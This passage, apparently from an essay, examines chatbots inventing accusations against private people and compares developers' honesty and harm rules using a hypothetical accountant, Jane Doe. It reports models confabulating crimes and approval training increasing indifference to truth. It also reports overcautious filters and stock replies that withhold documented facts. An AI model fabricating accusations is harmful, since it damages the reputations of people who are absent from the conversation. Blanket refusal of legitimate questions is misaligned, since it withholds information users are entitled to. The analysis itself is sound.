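In Grice's theory, an implication depends on what the speaker means, and it is doubtful that a chatbot means anything. But the demand that a model avoid giving false impressions can concern what a reasonable reader would conclude from the answer, whatever went on inside the model.

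### Whether models produce bullshit

Some philosophers think that talk of honesty misdescribes language models. Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes liars, who keep track of the truth to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true as long as it serves their purpose. In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this distinction to chatbots. They call text "soft" bullshit if its source has no concern for truth, and "hard" bullshit if the source also tries to mislead people about what it is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers built it to write humanlike text. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model normally perceives the world and has briefly misperceived it, and they have similar doubts about "confabulation".

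One objection is that indifference is an attitude, and a model may be no more capable of attitudes than a printer is. The soft definition avoids this objection by requiring only a lack of concern for truth, but that makes it broad enough to include printers too.

Another objection is that models' output depends on the truth more than the label suggests. Developers reward correct answers in post-training, and Ferrando and colleagues found internal signals that distinguish known names from unknown ones. Hicks and his colleagues could reply that a bluffer with a good memory is also often right. But then their label covers a model's true statements as well as its false ones. Like a general disclaimer, it doesn't help readers decide which accusation to doubt.

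*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, turns the question into one of degree. The researchers compared the probability a model internally assigned to a statement with what it told the user, and defined an index:

bullshit index = 1 − |correlation between internal belief and stated claim|

An index of 1 means that the model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs, and 0 means that they follow its beliefs exactly (or consistently reverse them, as a liar's would). The index rose after the usual training on human approval. That supports part of Frankfurt's diagnosis, since the models' claims depended less on their own estimates. But it also shows that training can change how indifferent a language model is to truth, so other training can presumably reduce that indifference.

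### Rash judgment and the value of a good name

These theories concern the speaker and the listener, while Oderberg, in *The Morality of Reputation and the Judgment of Others*, considers the person being talked about. He argues that a good name is worth more to most people than many material goods, partly because lost money is easier to recover. He considers an undeserved bad name the worst reputation to have because, unlike a deserved one, it is unjust to the person who bears it.

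Oderberg defines rash judgment as a firm conviction, without sufficient warrant, that someone has done wrong or has a bad character. Suspicion falls short of conviction, since someone may avoid a stranger on a dark street without concluding that he is a mugger. Oderberg also thinks a judgment can be rash even when the evidence would be good enough for an ordinary belief. To judge that a student plagiarized an essay, for example, one needs evidence that rules out every reasonable innocent explanation.

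Oderberg supports this with an imaginary sack in which 51 percent of the objects are "bingles" and 49 percent are "bongles". The two differ only in a long list of features, many of them hidden. The percentages are only a slight reason to presume that an object is a bingle, but the presumption becomes strong because showing otherwise would take so much work. He argues that people are similar because most are good overall and their motives and circumstances are hard to know.

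The analogy suits judgments of character better than the claims in this report's court cases. Whether someone sued Doe is a matter of record that can be checked without knowing her motives. Oderberg also concedes that it would be just as hard to prove that an object is a bingle. He answers that only negative judgments damage reputations, so his presumption depends on the harm of a mistake as well as on the evidence. The potential harm is still a good reason to ask for more evidence before calling someone a thief than before calling her an accountant.

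He adds that people should disclose even a proven fault only to those with a reason to know it, and should tell them only what bears on their dealings with the person. An employer assessing an applicant has such a reason, but a curious neighbor doesn't. A chatbot usually can't tell which of them is asking, but it can consider whether the information is already public, how serious it is and whether it bears on the question.

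Sometimes people should pass on a claim they can't support. In an example from Cuonzo's *Finding Truth Behind Backs and Through Grapevines* (2026), a stranger tells a teacher that there may be a gunman in the building. The teacher has no other evidence, but ought to warn a colleague who is about to walk in. Cuonzo thinks that an opening such as "I heard that" is at least transparent about the lack of evidence.

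Pat's warning is justified partly because somebody did speak to Pat and may have seen something. A model's invented accusation has no such source, so if the model wrote "I heard that Doe took client money", even the words "I heard" would be untrue. Pat's warning also names no culprit, and if it is wrong, the colleague loses only a few minutes.

### What developers ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values. One is honesty and transparency, meaning that a model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an earlier update, from August, that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

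The rules differ in how easily a user can override them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can change, whereas a model may adjust its tone to context. In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the ban on lying was a user-level rule, but "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, which context could override. A user who always asked for short, blunt answers might therefore have received an accusation without being told it was uncertain.

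The first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, giving no answer about Doe is better than inventing a lawsuit, even a hedged one.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, is stricter about honesty. The January 2026 version makes honesty almost an absolute rule. Claude should be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning", and it should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. The second requirement covers "I can't confirm that Doe took client money" almost exactly. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, was a 2025 rule against lying "by omitting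 important context". More broadly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writes that OpenAI uses rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened this difference.

Both companies' honesty rules mainly protect the user. Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to deceive "anyone it interacts with", and Doe is not in the conversation. A user can also waive much of the protection. OpenAI lets users explicitly ask for a different factual stance, and Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, which leaves out role-play and persuasive essays. Those exceptions make sense for fiction and debate, but when a user asks for an essay arguing that Doe is a thief, only the user has agreed to the falsehood. If the user then posts the essay, its readers won't see the instruction that produced it.

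Only the rules about harm protect her at that point, and they are less specific. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how severe and how reversible a harm would be, including harm to third parties. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an execution error, and noted that social media might amplify it. The October 2026 revision replaced the list of risks that included this example. Based on Mowshowitz's description of the new list, an invented accusation would come under "failures originating with GPT". Mowshowitz also reports more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private information, which would protect Doe from a leak of her medical records but not from an invented lawsuit.

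The 2025 version of Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app warned against factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. It did not list reputation, although damage to someone's reputation can cause financial harm, such as the loss of a job.

None of these published rules is known to set a standard of evidence for accusations against named people. OpenAI's note on its October revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions context, memory, oversight and side effects, but not accusations. The company may prefer to leave such cases to judgment. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to act well in situations their instructions don't address.

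Models also don't always follow the rules written for them. In tests that OpenAI designed to cover the whole Model Spec, compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures combine every kind of rule, so a model could score well overall and still do badly on questions about private people.

### A graded response

The four demands suggest different replies depending on the evidence. Each row below gives a different hypothetical history for Jane Doe, and in each a firm that may hire her asks the model about her.

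| What the model has | Reply |
|---|---|
| A documented fact | The state accountancy board suspended Jane Doe's license for six months in 2021 for mixing client money with her own, and restored it in 2022. (With a link to the decision and the relevant passage) |
| A real accusation | In 2024 a judge dismissed a lawsuit in which a bakery accused Jane Doe, its former accountant, of taking $40,000. Doe had denied it. (With a link to the court record) |
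| A question about why she stole from clients, and nothing to support it | I have found no report that Jane Doe stole from clients or that anyone has accused her of it. |
| No information | I have no reliable information about an accountant named Jane Doe. |

Before giving either sourced reply, the model has to establish that the document is about the right Jane Doe. A matching employer or license number would help, but a matching name is not enough. If the model can't tell, it should ask which Jane Doe the user means.

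Naming the accountancy board in the same sentence as the documented fact gives a reader who repeats the story a chance to pass the source along. This argument is based on how people retell rumors, and nobody has tested it on chatbot answers. Showing the passage has better support, from the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The reply also mentions that Doe got her license back, because leaving that out would create a false impression.

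The accusation requires the most care. "Doe allegedly took $40,000" would leave out the accuser, the denial and the outcome. The reply puts the dismissal first because a shortened retelling is then more likely to keep it, though this is also an untested inference. If the case is still open, the model should give the date of its information, since "a lawsuit accuses her" may become misleading within a week.

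Even this wording may hurt Doe. In the experiments by Baum and colleagues, qualifiers made little difference to how people judged strangers, though the experiments didn't test stronger grounds for doubt, such as a lawsuit's dismissal. Experiments on retractions are more encouraging for private people. Whether to mention the lawsuit therefore depends partly on the question. A firm that asks about complaints from clients has a reason to know, and hiding the case would mislead it. Someone who only wants to know where Doe works has no such reason, and Oderberg's condition would favor leaving the lawsuit out.

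When the question assumes a theft, the model has to reject that assumption first, because Jung and Gonen found in experiments that models invent more when a question presupposes that something exists. The choice of wording rests on reasoning rather than experiments. "She did not steal from clients" would claim more than the model knows, and guessing at her motive would accept the accusation. The reply mentions theft only because the user raised it. It should end after rejecting the assumption, since models sometimes follow a denial with a new falsehood.

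When the model has no information about a person, its reply should be equally short and shouldn't list offenses it didn't find. Nahar and colleagues showed that users dislike refusals, so companies will be tempted to have the model invent a plausible career history. The model could instead suggest where to look, such as the public register of licensed accountants. It is unknown whether that would make users more satisfied.

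A developer may instead have its models decline every question about private people's criminal or disciplinary records. The models would then withhold information about Doe's suspension as well as the dismissed lawsuit.

### The objection from accountability

The main argument against caution is that people may need to know facts like that suspension. A firm that hires Doe without learning about it may put its clients' money at risk. If the person is a minister or the head of a company, many more people have an interest in the facts, and the person has more ways to hide them. Powerful people can settle cases privately, require silence in return and threaten to sue. If companies respond by making models too cautious, those who complain most effectively will get the most protection.

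The filter on Brian Hood's name and Gemini 1.5 Flash's stock replies to political questions are early signs of this, because both withheld well-documented facts.

Requiring documents also biases a model against true claims that no one has recorded. Cuonzo discusses graduate students who warn one another not to be alone with a certain professor. She considers gossip morally questionable in itself but accepts it here, because the students can't speak openly without risking retaliation. Their warning may be true and important for years before any court or newspaper records it, and a model that requires a document won't pass it on during that time.

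The objection also has a point about respect. Hiding an accusation because readers might misjudge it treats them as less capable than the people who decide what to hide. Readers already deal with doubtful information every day, in weather forecasts and in news reports of criminal trials. The revised Model Spec's values include human agency, which Newsroom America summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

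These arguments are strong against blanket refusal but much weaker against the graded response, under which a model reports documented wrongdoing with its source. Even Oderberg, who is stricter about reputation than most people, allows private citizens to reveal an official's dishonesty, accepts judgments based on court findings and permits warnings to people at risk. He would protect a celebrity's undeserved good name, which seems too generous when the celebrity's fame helps sell something. Developers should ask models for less restraint as a person's public power grows. The need for a source stays the same, because an invented crime is no more informative when it is attributed to a senator than to a private citizen.

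The students' warning is harder to answer. It is worth hearing because it comes from someone who has met the professor or one of his victims, and because the listener can judge that person's reliability. A confabulated warning has no such source. But a model may also have learned a true accusation from a forum post that it can no longer locate, and the graded response would suppress that too, which is a real drawback. People can still warn one another directly, and reporters can look for the evidence that a model lacks.

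As for respect, withholding a confabulated claim takes away no evidence that readers could have weighed. How much a claim should change a reader's mind depends on how much more likely the model was to write it if it were true:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the claim if true ÷ chance of the claim if false)

Suppose that clients have sued one accountant in 200 over missing money. If a model is just as likely to claim this about an accountant who was never sued as about one who was, the probability that the claim is true stays at 0.5 percent. If the model is ten times as likely to make the claim about an accountant who was sued, perhaps because it retains traces of a news report, the probability rises to about 5 percent. Roughly 19 out of 20 such accusations would still be false, so it is more sensible for the model to search for the report than to repeat the accusation.

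Invented accusations can also make it harder to hold powerful people to account. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno report survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true report of a scandal as misinformation gained support when the report was in writing, but not when it was on video. Such denials presumably become more plausible each time people learn that a chatbot has invented a crime.
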